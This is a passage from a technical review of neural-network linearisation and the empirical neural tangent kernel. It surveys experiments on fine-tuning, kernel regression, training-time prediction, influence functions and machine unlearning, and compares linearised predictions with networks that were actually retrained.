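$$\tilde f_T(x)=f(x;\theta_0)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_{t-1})\cdot(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}).$$

Each term in the telescoping model uses the gradient at the weights the network had just before that training step. The experiment used a three-layer ReLU network of width 200, trained on 1,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 3 and 5 apart. With small learning rates, the telescoping model's average error on test images was negligible, and orders of magnitude below that of a single expansion at the initial weights. Larger steps made the model less accurate, and AdamW needed smaller learning rates than plain gradient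 descent because it takes larger steps.

After training to the label 8.296, the two-weight network $f=a^3x_1+b^3x_2$ from the previous section outputs 0.296 at $(0,1)$. A single expansion evaluated at the final weights gives 0.25. A chain of five expansions spaced along the real training path gives 0.286, and a chain of fifty gives 0.295. The linearised retraining prediction is much further off, at 0.547, because it has to estimate the final weights from the initial gradients, which puts $b$ at 1.06 instead of 0.667. The chain uses the real training path, and even the single expansion that Jeffares and colleagues used as their baseline needs the real trained weights, which are never available to a retraining prediction.

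The telescoping model is meant for analysing training, not replacing it. It needs the gradient for every training and test example at every step, which takes more computation than training the network. With the squared loss, it expresses each output as a weighted sum of the training labels plus a term from the initial network. Predicting the effect of a changed label or an added example still requires retraining, because the coefficients in that sum depend on the kernels along the training path, and either change alters the path.

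## Experiments that expand around trained weights

A network that has already learned useful features should need to change them less, so a linearisation around pretrained or trained weights ought to work better than one around random weights. Most studies test this by comparing the linear model's test accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning's, which shows whether the gradients at the expansion point are good features for the new task. A few compare outputs, loss curves or kernels during fine-tuning, which shows whether the network behaves like its linearisation. Predicting the result of retraining requires the outputs to agree, and two models with the same accuracy can have different outputs.

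### Kernel regression with pretrained image classifiers

Wei and colleagues took four residual networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and gave them new random output layers. On each of four other tasks, they compared ordinary fine-tuning, kernel regression on the empirical NTK at the pretrained weights, and linear regression on the activations of the last hidden layer. The figures are error rates on test images, in percent.

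| Network and task | Last layer only | Empirical NTK | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 14.0 | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 | 33.9 | 19.0 | 15.9 |
| ResNet-50 on Flowers-102 | 9.7 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| ResNet-101 on Food-101 | 33.7 | 21.3 | 15.3 |

Kernel regression at pretrained weights came within 1.4 to 6 points of fine-tuning. Samarin and colleagues' LeNet, linearised at random initial weights, trailed the full network by 20 points on CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues attribute the benefit of pretraining to closer alignment between the new task's labels and the kernel's large-eigenvalue directions, which outweighs a less favourable decay of the eigenvalues.

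These error rates only loosely limit how often the fine-tuned network and the kernel agree on individual images. On CIFAR-100, the two could give different answers on as few as 3.1% of the test images or as many as 34.9%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

Wei and colleagues also estimated the kernel's error on new data from the training set alone. Their estimator, generalised cross-validation, multiplies the training error by

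$$\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\hat\lambda_i}\Big)^{-2},$$

where $\hat\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/N$ and $\lambda$ is the ridge on the same scale. For the two-example matrix with eigenvalues 3 and 1 and $\lambda=0.5$, the factor is 7.1. The estimate followed the true error closely over many dataset sizes and ridges, so it is a cheap way to choose a ridge. But it estimates the linear model's error, not its distance from the fine-tuned network.

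They also measured the length of the regression's coefficient vector, which is the distance the linearised network's weights move. With a randomly initialised ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, this distance grew faster than the square root of the number of examples. Adding data therefore takes the weights further from their initial values, where the expansion is accurate.

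### A linear model that competes with fine-tuning

Achille, Golatkar and colleagues (2021), in *LQF*, set out to make the linearised network good enough to use in place of the real one. On ten image datasets, the median error of a plainly linearised ResNet-50 was 47% higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning, not much better than the 71% for retraining the last layer alone. Three changes, which together they call linear quadratic fine-tuning (LQF), cut this to 12%:

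- They replaced cross-entropy with the squared loss, multiplied the targets by 15 and penalised distance from the pretrained weights. The linearised output is an inner product over tens of millions of weights, with no normalisation layer to keep it bounded. Under cross-entropy it can grow until the softmax saturates, after which only the last layer trains effectively.
- They replaced ReLU with leaky ReLU, which passes on a small fraction of a negative input instead of zero. If a unit's gradient is zero at the pretrained weights, it stays zero throughout linearised training.
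- They preconditioned the gradient with K-FAC, an approximation to the inverse of the loss's second-derivative matrix, so that steep and flat directions train at similar speeds. During ordinary fine-tuning of one network, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature fell from 1,482 to 180 without any such help. A linearised network keeps the curvature it starts with.

These are test errors in percent for eight of the ten datasets. The last five rows are in order of increasing distance from ImageNet.

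| Data | Fine-tuning | LQF | Plain linearisation | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 objects | 14.1 | 14.5 | 15.4 | 15.7 |
| MIT-67 indoor scenes | 20.5 | 20.7 | 23.1 | 24.3 |
| Chest X-rays | 4.6 | 7.1 | 9.5 | 11.2 |
| Stanford Dogs | 13.8 | 12.4 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| Oxford Flowers | 7.1 | 7.1 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| CUB-200 birds | 19.6 | 24.0 | 28.4 | 29.2 |
| Aircraft | 14.5 | 34.5 | 48.4 | 54.2 |
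| Stanford Cars | 9.6 | 27.1 | 39.4 | 47.3 |

When Achille and colleagues removed the changes one at a time, going back to cross-entropy hurt performance most, followed by dropping K-FAC. K-FAC is a preconditioner, and preconditioning does not change the minimum of a quadratic loss, so the runs without it had evidently not reached the minimum. The Flowers results also suggest incomplete training. Plain linearisation of a ResNet-50 gave a 13.3% error, while Wei and colleagues got 7.0% by directly solving the squared-loss regression for the same type of network. The two set-ups differ in detail, but much of the poor reputation of linearised networks seems to come from how people trained them.

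The remaining gap on aircraft and cars is harder to attribute to training. These tasks depend on small details that ImageNet features don't capture well, and a linearised network can't learn new features. Replacing the average of the last layer's activations with their covariance lowered the error on cars from 27.1% to 16.3%, still above the 9.6% from fine-tuning. With only a few examples per class, LQF usually beat fine-tuning, though again not on aircraft.

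These results don't show that an ordinary fine-tuned ResNet-50 is nearly linear, because the two models differed in loss, activation function and optimiser, and Achille and colleagues compared their error rates, not their outputs.

Their experiment on incremental data is closer to retraining. They split the MIT-67 training set into 30 batches of 178 images, added one batch at a time, and continued training on all the data so far after each addition. Ordinary fine-tuning did substantially worse when continued this way than when restarted from the pretrained weights each time. LQF stayed close to the restarted network throughout. The algebra of warm and cold starts implies this for a model with one minimum, because the starting point does not matter once training converges.

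Deploying the linearised network itself avoids the main difficulty of this subject, because the closed-form prediction is then exact for the model in use, apart from numerical approximations such as K-FAC. However, the linearised network loses accuracy on tasks far from the pretraining data. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) lists later uses of linearised fine-tuning, including privacy-preserving updates, continual learning and task arithmetic, in which engineers add the weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs. In a linearised network, the effects of those changes on the output add up exactly.

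### Predicting the loss curve before training

Zancato, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Training Time Without Training*, tested the behaviour of ordinary fine-tuned networks. They wanted to know how many steps a pretrained network would need to reach a given training loss, and they answered by simulating its linearisation. With the squared loss and full-batch training, the linearised network's loss is

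$$L_t=r^\top e^{-2\eta Kt}\,r,$$

where $r$ holds the residuals at the pretrained weights. In the worked example with eigenvalues 3 and 1, cutting the loss to a tenth takes $\eta t=0.38$ if the residuals lie along the first eigenvector and $1.15$ if they lie along the other. A task trains quickly if the gradients already separate its classes along the directions with the largest eigenvalues.

With cross-entropy loss, the equation for the outputs has no closed-form solution, so Zancato and colleagues solved it numerically and added a noise term to account for random batches. For momentum $m$, they replaced the learning rate $\eta$ with $\eta/(1-m)$. The networks were ResNets pretrained on ImageNet. Each task used five random classes from one of seven datasets, usually with 150 images per class, and the budget was 150 steps. They defined training time as the first step at which the loss came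 within a set percentage of its final value.

The predictions were within 13% of the true time in 95% of cases for full-batch training, and within 20% for random batches. They took between 1/45 and 1/30 of the computation of actual training. With random batches, the fitted slope of predicted against actual time was between 0.78 and 0.91 on every dataset, so the linearised networks tended to converge somewhat sooner than the real ones.

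The errors grew where the theory suggests they should. For the strictest threshold, they were 5 to 10 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 6 to 21 steps at 0.005. Predictions were slightly worse for larger datasets, which move the weights further from their starting values, and for smaller batches, perhaps because the noise term is only approximate. Errors were highest on a dataset of surface textures, the task least like ImageNet.

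The weights of the linearised network and the real one could follow substantially different paths while their outputs on the training images stayed close. Different weight changes can produce the same outputs, so the linearised network can still predict well when its weights don't match. However, agreement on the training images is weaker evidence of an accurate approximation than it seems, because both models are trained to fit the same labels. A predicted loss curve can also match the real one because errors on individual images cancel out.

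Zancato and colleagues also predict how much longer a network would train on a larger dataset, without seeing the extra examples. The kernel's eigenvalues roughly follow a power law, $\lambda_k=c\,k^{-s}$, so they estimate $c$ and $s$ from a subset of the data and extrapolate the remaining eigenvalues. This works only if the new data comes from the same source, and it does not predict the network's outputs.

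### Same accuracy, different outputs

In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2024) computed a kernel from a network's trained weights and fitted a linear model on that kernel to the same training labels. Earlier studies had judged such kernel models by test accuracy. Engel and colleagues objected that accuracy doesn't show which examples each model gets right, so they compared the probabilities that the network and the kernel model gave to the correct class of each test example.

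Their measure was Kendall's $\tau$, the share of example pairs that both models rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. They recommend a kernel that sums over the classes and divides by the lengths of the gradients:

$$\frac{\sum_c g_c(x)\cdot g_c(x')}{\sqrt{\sum_c\|g_c(x)\|^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_c\|g_c(x')\|^2}},$$

where $g_c(x)$ is the gradient of the logit for class $c$. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, this trace kernel gave values of $\tau$ from 0.70 to 0.88, and its accuracy was within about 2 points of the network's.

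The comparison between kernels is more informative. The table covers a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and the language model BERT fine-tuned on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. The "shared mistakes" score measures how much the two models misclassify the same examples as the same class.

| Network | Kernel | Accuracy minus network's (points) | Kendall's $\tau$ | Shared mistakes |
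|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Trace kernel | −0.30 | 0.776 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-18 | Trace kernel, not normalised | −0.52 | 0.658 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-18 | Pseudo-NTK, projected | −0.30 | 0.407 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-18 | Last-layer activations | −0.20 | 0.630 | 0.73 |
| BERT | Trace kernel | +0.1 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| BERT | Trace kernel, not normalised | +0.6 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| BERT | Pseudo-NTK, projected | +0.5 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
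| BERT | Last-layer activations | −0.1 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

On ResNet-18, the trace kernel and the projected pseudo-NTK have the same accuracy, but the trace kernel orders about 89% of pairs the same way the network does, compared with about 70% for the projected pseudo-NTK. Measures of agreement with the network can also rank kernels differently. On BERT, the kernel with the highest $\tau$ shares the fewest mistakes with the network.

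The starkest case was a network that Engel and colleagues trained on images, a tenth of which they had given a yellow square and a false label. On test images with the square, the trace kernel without normalisation matched the network's accuracy to within 0.13 points, but $\tau$ was only 0.125.

The unnormalised kernel matches the linearised network most closely, since dividing by the gradient lengths doesn't correspond to any actual training run. Its lower scores are therefore the relevant ones here, though the test is also harder than predicting the effect of retraining. The stand-in has to rebuild the network's entire output from similarities to the training data, whereas linearised retraining prediction starts from the network's current output and estimates only the change. So a low $\tau$ for a stand-in doesn't show that the predicted change is wrong.

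Computing time is a practical obstacle. The trace kernel for ResNet-18 took 389 hours to compute on one graphics processor. Projecting the gradients onto 10,240 random directions beforehand reduced the time to 1.12 hours and lowered $\tau$ only from 0.776 to 0.737.

### Language models and small datasets

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million weights, pretrained to fill in blanks in text. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class and drew five random training sets for each. In most runs they recast the task as filling in a blank. For a film review, they appended "It was" and a blank, then compared the model's scores for words such as "great" and "terrible".

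They applied three tests, with thresholds they chose by hand:

- Kernel regression reaches at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.
- The first-order expansion, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, recovers at least half of the improvement that fine-tuning made.
- The average relative change in the kernel's entries during fine-tuning is below 2.

Kernel regression passed its test on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 tasks consistently passed all three, which Malladi and colleagues call kernel behaviour. With 64 examples per class and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), some of the accuracies were:

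| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Sentiment of customer reviews (CR) | 94.3 | 93.7 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 72.8 | 67.3 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

The thresholds are lenient. If every kernel entry tripled, the relative change would be exactly 2. On QNLI, kernel regression reaches 92% of the fine-tuned accuracy, but the task has two classes, so guessing is right about half the time, and the kernel achieves only about three quarters of the fine-tuned network's gain over guessing. The kernel "solves" QNLI even though the expansion test failed for all five training sets, which means the network doesn't follow its linearisation.

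The expansion test also uses the weights that fine-tuning actually reached, which a retraining prediction doesn't have.

Malladi and colleagues explain the successes by the size of the initial residuals. They prove that fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour as the width grows if the pretrained model's errors on the new task vanish in the same limit. This condition is plausible with a good prompt, which turns the task into one the model has already been trained to do. A new output layer doesn't do this, and without prompts the kernel trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 points on tasks where it trailed by 3 with prompts. The failures fit this account, since the prompt for TREC was just a colon and the one for SNLI produced ungrammatical sentences. But the explanation is partly after the fact, and Malladi and colleagues admit that tasks about whether one sentence follows from another remain puzzling.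 On SNLI, which is one of these tasks, the pretrained model did much better than chance, yet the kernel failed.

### Adam and larger learning rates

Most language models train with Adam, and the ordinary kernel does not describe it. Early in training with a small learning rate, Adam moves every weight by roughly the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Malladi and colleagues derive the matching kernel,

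$$\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)\big),$$

where $x'$ is the training example and $x$ the input whose output changes. It isn't symmetric. In the two-weight network from the start, the gradients at the inputs 3 and 1 were $(6,3)$ and $(2,1)$. Training on 1 affects the output at 3 with strength 9, while training on 3 affects the output at 1 with strength 3. The ordinary kernel gives 15 both ways.

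Regression with the sign-based kernel did about as well as regression with the ordinary one on most tasks, but the asymmetric version reached only 21.0% accuracy on TREC with 64 examples per class, compared with 92.6% for fine-tuning with Adam. Malladi and colleagues suspect the cause is the non-standard solver that an asymmetric kernel requires. They also cite concurrent work showing that no kernel describes Adam late in training when batches are large.

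On AG News, a task of classifying news articles by topic, kernel regression matched fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with Adam didn't show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to their search over learning rates, which selected a larger rate than the task needed because it gave the best accuracy. Tuning the learning rate for accuracy may therefore push the network out of the regime that the prediction assumes.

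### A penalty on distance, tested on language models

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues proved bounds on the gap under a penalty $\lambda$ on distance from the pretrained weights, and also measured it by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains only an added product $BA$ of two thin matrices, here of rank 8. This adds its own nonlinearity, because the output depends on the product of two changing matrices even where it is linear in $W$.

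Besides cross-entropy and AdamW, the runs used a selective penalty, which switches off whenever moving further from the pretrained weights would still lower the unpenalised loss. It is therefore off at the minimum of an ordinary penalised loss, where the data and the penalty pull equally in opposite directions. In the one-weight model $f=\theta$ with label 1 and $\lambda=2$, a constant penalty stops the weight at 0.5, while the selective penalty lets it reach 1. In real runs, noise from random batches keeps turning the penalty on, but the result need not match kernel regression with a ridge.

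For CoLA and SST-2, the table gives how far the weights moved, the length of the vector of output differences between the network and its linearisation, and the network's accuracy in percent.

| $\lambda$ | CoLA distance | CoLA output gap | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 distance | SST-2 output gap | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 1.47 | 79.67 | 2.519 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.822 | 1.28 | 80.15 | 1.589 | 3.40 | 92.4 |
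| 0.5 | 0.695 | 1.32 | 80.15 | 0.700 | 3.33 | 93.0 |
| 1 | 0.615 | 1.27 | 80.24 | 0.520 | 3.22 | 92.8 |
| 2 | 0.526 | 1.25 | 79.38 | 0.424 | 2.96 | 92.4 |
| 5 | 0.404 | 1.39 | 80.44 | 0.369 | 2.64 | 91.5 |
| 10 | 0.350 | 1.12 | 79.57 | 0.336 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.280 | 1.06 | 74.59 | 0.292 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

The penalty kept the weights closer to their starting values, with little loss of accuracy up to $\lambda=10$. Its effect on the output gap is much less clear. On CoLA, the distance fell by 71% between no penalty and the strongest one, but the gap fell by only 28%. The error of a first-order expansion shrinks with the square of the distance, so the gap would have fallen by about 90% if it came only from curvature. If the linearised network trained without the penalty, as it does in the proof, part of the gap would come from the two models training towards different end points.

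On SST-2, adding a small penalty raised the gap between the two models from 2.79 to 3.40, even though the weights moved 37% less. The gap fell steadily only as the penalty increased further. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues interpret the table as showing that stronger regularisation brings the two models closer together. That holds for the strongest penalties, but on each task the gap is smallest where accuracy is lowest.

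On SST-2, the reported Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predicted probabilities ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. For comparison, the divergence is 0.37 when one model gives a class a probability of 90% and the other gives it 50%. If the reported figures are averages per example, the linearised network approximated the fine-tuned network's individual outputs poorly, even where the fine-tuned network was 93% accurate.

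### The condition number as a forecast

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also claim that the kernel can be used to predict how well fine-tuning will go. They compute the empirical NTK on 32 random training examples, add $\sigma=0.0001$ to its diagonal, and take its condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. A low condition number is supposed to indicate low loss and high accuracy. Computing the kernel took 33 seconds on CoLA, where fine-tuning took 187 seconds, and 245 seconds on the Yelp restaurant reviews, where fine-tuning took almost 13 hours.

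The experiments compared four choices of which weights to train, on four datasets. On Yelp, the kernels' condition numbers were 39, 274, 1,336 and 4,167, and the accuracies were 88.23, 88.20, 88.21 and 88.24. The condition number varied by a factor of about 100 while accuracy varied by only 0.04 points, and the worst-conditioned kernel had the highest accuracy. Results on the IMDb film reviews were similar, with condition numbers from 10 to 5,899 and accuracies from 89.49 to 89.56. SST-2 was the only dataset where accuracy fell as the condition number rose, from 83.60 to 82.68.

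Rahimi Afzal and colleagues reply that the comparison is fair only when the number and type of trained weights stay the same, because the appropriate $\sigma$ depends on them. They therefore keep the choice of trained weights fixed and compare datasets, and they call the correlation perfect when the query and value matrices of layers 0 and 11 are trained. It is perfect for the loss but not for accuracy, since IMDb has both a higher condition number than Yelp (5,899 against 4,167) and a higher accuracy. A ranking of four datasets mostly separates grammar judgements, which are hard for these models, from sentiment judgements, and it doesn't help anyone decide which weights to train or which examples to add.

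The measure is also noisy. Across five random draws of 32 examples, it ranged from 26 to 37 for the same trained weights. That range is wider than some of the differences between datasets, such as 36 for IMDb against 35 for Yelp with the language model GPT-2. With OPT-125M, another small language model, Yelp had a higher condition number than IMDb (310 against 210), and accuracy on Yelp was 12 points higher.

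The smallest eigenvalue was almost always near zero, so the condition number mainly reflects the largest one, and hence the overall size of the gradients. The lower limit in the paper's bound on training error falls as the largest eigenvalue grows, so the bound doesn't imply that a large one is a bad sign. In a separate test, using the growth of the largest eigenvalue to choose additional layers led to the layers with the lowest training loss on CoLA and SST-2. The evidence for predicting results across datasets is much weaker.

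### Larger models

RoBERTa-base, GPT-2 and OPT-125M are small by current standards, and there is less evidence for larger models. Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, report that the first-order approximation is relevant in practice for local updates of large language models. Fine-tuning takes many updates, and the gradients can change during them, so this result supports the approximation for much smaller weight changes than retraining makes.

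Chang and colleagues also compared the gradients of statements and their negations in two Qwen3 models and in Olmo3-7B, using the last transformer block and the output layer. The cosine similarity was about 0.85. If the two gradients have equal length, an update along the statement's gradient that raises its score by 1 also raises the score of its negation by about 0.85, to first order. A kernel entry therefore measures shared sensitivity to the weights, which can conflict with the logical relation between two sentences. The linearised network would predict this side effect, and would do so correctly if the update is small enough.

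Small weight changes are not a guarantee of accuracy either. Zheng and Proutiere (2026), in *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, warn that in highly nonlinear models such as large language models, even small perturbations of the weights can produce large differences in loss between LoRA and full fine-tuning. They nevertheless use the linearised closed form to choose LoRA's starting matrices. For the squared loss, the predicted difference in outputs between full fine-tuning and LoRA is

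$$\big\|(\Pi_{\text{full}}-\Pi_{\text{LoRA}})\,r\big\|,$$

where $r$ holds the residuals and each $\Pi$ projects onto the output changes that the corresponding method can produce. They pick starting matrices that make this small, and report faster convergence and better results than existing versions of LoRA on standard language benchmarks. The linearisation only has to point to useful directions here, because real training then corrects its errors. A retraining prediction has no such correction, since nobody trains the network afterwards.

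## Tests against networks that were actually retrained

A kernel model can match a network's accuracy and still mispredict how the network responds to new data. The direct test is to change the training set, retrain the network and compare its outputs with the prediction. Each change requires at least one training run, so researchers have mostly tested small networks. They have removed data far more often than they have added it.

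### Adding data to a trained network

Scannell, Mereu and colleagues (2024), in *Function-space Parameterization of Neural Networks for Sequential Learning*, tested the case where data are added. They linearise a trained network around its weights and convert the result to a Gaussian process, a form of kernel regression that also gives an uncertainty for each prediction. Its kernel is the empirical NTK divided by the strength of the network's weight decay. To avoid storing a matrix over all the data, they choose a limited number of training inputs as reference points and summarise the dataset in one vector and one matrix, whose sizes are set by the number of reference points. Both are sums over the training examples, so they can include a new example by adding its term, even if the old data are no longer available.

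Unlike the linearised retraining prediction, this method drops the constant part of the expansion, so the kernel model has to reproduce the network's whole output from the data.

Scannell and colleagues trained networks on three small regression datasets, then added more data either with the update or by retraining from scratch on all the data. They scored the results by negative log predictive density, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the true values.

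| Data | Score after update | Score after retraining | Update time (seconds) | Retraining time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 18.22 |
| Boston | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 7.48 |
| Protein | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 30.61 |

The update came close to retraining and was between 37 and about 450 times faster. A gap of 0.03 means the updated model gave the true values about 3% less probability density than the retrained model did, as a geometric mean. But the score is averaged over the test set and depends on the model's uncertainty as well as its outputs, so the two models could still disagree on individual inputs.

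On image datasets the updates didn't improve predictions, although the kernel model was about as accurate as the network before them. With 3,200 reference points and no update, it classified 78.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 77.0% for the network. Scannell and colleagues suspect that the kernel is inaccurate away from the training data, and updating on new examples depends on its accuracy there. They also warn that the model becomes outdated as data accumulate, because its expansion point stays fixed.

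### Leverage and the factor that influence functions drop

Most other tests remove data, and for a linearised network the two operations are closely related. Suppose the network has reached the minimum of the squared loss with a ridge $\beta$, and let $A=G^\top G+\beta I$, the matrix of second derivatives of that loss. Take one training example with gradient $g$ and remaining residual $r$, and remove it. A Newton step jumps to the minimum of the quadratic function that matches the loss's slope and curvature at the current weights. Here the loss really is quadratic, so a single Newton step lands exactly on the retrained weights, and the output at an input with gradient $g_x$ changes by

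$$-\frac{g_x^\top A^{-1}g}{1-h}\;r,\qquad h=g^\top A^{-1}g.$$

The number $h$ is the example's leverage, the amount by which the fitted output on the example rises if its own label rises by 1. It lies between 0 and 1. In kernel terms, it is the example's diagonal entry in $K(K+\beta I)^{-1}$.

Adding an example with residual $r'$ also takes one Newton step, and changes the output by

$$\frac{g_x^\top A^{-1}g}{1+\ell}\;r',\qquad \ell=g^\top A^{-1}g,$$

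where $A$ now covers only the old data. This is the one-example update derived earlier, with a ridge included and $\ell=u/\beta$.

An influence function gives each example a weight in the loss, 1 if the example is present and 0 if it is absent, and extrapolates linearly from the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. This gives the same two expressions without their denominators. Removing an example with a residual of 0.1 and a leverage of 0.8 shifts the output at that example by $-0.8\cdot0.1/0.2=-0.4$. The influence function gives $-0.8\cdot0.1=-0.08$, a fifth of the true change.

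The error goes the other way when an example is added. In the earlier worked example, with a ridge of 0.1, adding the new point raises the test output by 0.63, and removing it again lowers the output by the same amount. An influence function computed before the addition predicts a rise of 10.2, and one computed afterwards predicts that removal will lower the output by only 0.04. If the new example has weight $w$, the test output rises by $10.24\,w/(1+15.24\,w)$. This curve is steep near $w=0$, where the first estimate takes its slope, and almost flat near $w=1$, where the second does.

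When the leverage is small, as it usually is in a large dataset with much repetition, the curve is nearly straight and the denominators have little effect. The denominators matter most for unusual examples, which look-ahead acquisition is meant to find.

Without a ridge, a network that fits all its labels has leverage 1 and residual 0 on every example, provided its kernel matrix is invertible. The removal formula then gives zero divided by zero. The kernel form still works at $\beta=0$. After example $i$ is removed, its residual is $a_i/[(K+\beta I)^{-1}]_{ii}$, where $a_i$ is its regression coefficient. Since the residual was zero before the removal, the output on the example changes by minus this amount.

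### Removing data through the kernel

One reason to remove training examples is machine unlearning, which aims to erase their effect from a finished model, for instance because someone has withdrawn their data. *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020) uses the network's NTK linearisation to build a scrubbing procedure. The procedure minimises two upper bounds on what an attacker could learn about the deleted examples, one for an attacker who has the weights and one for an attacker who can only query the network a limited number of times.

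A bound showing low leakage doesn't establish that the scrubbed network's outputs match those of a network retrained without the data. *Forgetting Outside the Box* notes that a model that outputs random vectors would forget perfectly but be useless.

Sun and Valaee (2026), in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, compare the results of their data removal method with actual retraining. They use the kernel form of a linearised network with a ridge penalty on distance from the expansion point, and solve for one coefficient per example and output. With the squared loss, each coefficient at the minimum is the corresponding residual divided by the penalty strength. Removing an example sets its coefficients to zero, so the system of equations for the remaining coefficients gets smaller as more data is removed.

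Sun and Valaee call the result an influence function, but its exact form is a Newton step, because it uses the second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data. With the squared loss, it keeps the factor $1-h$. For cases where only a small share of the data is removed, they offer a version that takes less computation and uses the second derivatives of the loss on all the data.

They first trained linearised networks on 2,000 MNIST and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, then removed 10% to 90% of the data, either from the whole set or from one class. The kernel version stayed close to the retrained model and usually ran faster than the ordinary version, which works with all the weights. These runs check the algebra and the solver but not the linear approximation, because a linearised network is already linear in its weights. In their test on infinitely wide networks, the estimates for ten test images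 were accurate after they removed half the data, but this test has the same limitation because the kernel of such a network can't change.

The informative test used an ordinary network, a fully connected ReLU network with two hidden layers of width 2,048, trained to tell the handwritten digits 3 and 8 apart. Sun and Valaee trained the network and its linearisation on 5,000 images of each digit, using the squared loss and full-batch gradient descent for 4,000 epochs. They repeated this for several values of $\lambda$, a penalty on distance from the random initial weights. They then removed images of both digits, estimated the resulting network with each version of the influence function, and compared each estimate with a network retrained without those images.

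In this experiment, with a larger $\lambda$, the network's weights and outputs stayed closer to those of its linearisation, and both removal estimates matched the retrained network more closely. With a smaller $\lambda$, the estimates became unreliable. However, test accuracy fell progressively as $\lambda$ grew.

The penalty in this test pulled the network towards random weights, which carry no information about digits, so some loss of accuracy is unsurprising. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used a penalty that pulled towards pretrained weights, and it barely reduced accuracy unless it was very strong. They didn't test removal, so their runs don't show whether such a penalty also makes retraining predictable.

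### The counterfactual that influence functions match

In ordinary networks, influence functions miss for more reasons than the dropped factor. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, removed single examples and divided the distance between the estimate and a network retrained from its initial weights into five parts:

- The warm-start gap arises because continuing from the trained weights ends somewhere else than starting over.
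- The proximity gap comes from the ridge, which this literature calls damping and which real retraining usually lacks.
- The non-convergence gap appears when the original training stopped early. Retraining then mostly shows the effect of more training.
- The linearisation error is the one that the theorems on wide networks concern.
- The solver error comes from approximating the inverse matrix.

Bae and colleagues tested models ranging from logistic regression to a two-layer transformer, and measured each of the five parts as a distance between outputs on the training set. For logistic regression, all five were small. For neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps dominated, and the linearisation and solver errors were usually at least ten times smaller. The non-convergence gap was the largest in the transformer, which they trained for only ten epochs.

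They therefore defined a different target, the proximal Bregman response function. With the squared loss, removing an example with loss $L_i$ under this definition means finding the weights that minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tfrac12\big(f(x_j;\theta)-f(x_j;\theta_s)\big)^2-\frac1N L_i(\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2,$$

where $\theta_s$ are the current weights. The labels have disappeared from the sum, and the current outputs have taken their place. The minimum therefore shows how the network responds to the loss of one example while everything else pushes it to stay the same. The update formula for adding an example has the same property once the term $\Theta(x,X)K^{-1}r$, the effect of further training on the old data, is left out. The influence function goes one step further and replaces $L_i$ with its tangent, which is how it loses the denominator.

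For five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, the table gives the rank correlation between the influence function's estimates of the change in test loss and the actual change under each kind of retraining.

| Network | Cold start | Warm start | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
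| VGG-13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each comparison uses 20 removals, so chance would often produce correlations of 0.2 in either direction. The correlations in the cold-start column are indistinguishable from zero, even though the retrained networks started from the same initial weights as the original. The warm-start correlations are little better and inconsistent. The estimates do track the proximal Bregman response, though less reliably for LeNet.

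The small linearisation error is encouraging, but the test set-up favoured a small error, because a ridge penalty limited how far the weights moved and the retraining runs for this target lasted only half as many epochs as the original run. In further tests on a fully connected network, the linearisation error fell as the network got wider and rose sharply as more examples were removed. A larger ridge penalty reduced the linearisation error but increased the proximity gap.

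Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question from what a retrained network will output. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the same view for language models. This is a good defence of using influence functions to find mislabelled or influential examples. It doesn't help someone who wants to predict a retrained network's outputs, because the gaps that Bae and colleagues attribute to the difference between the questions are errors for that purpose.

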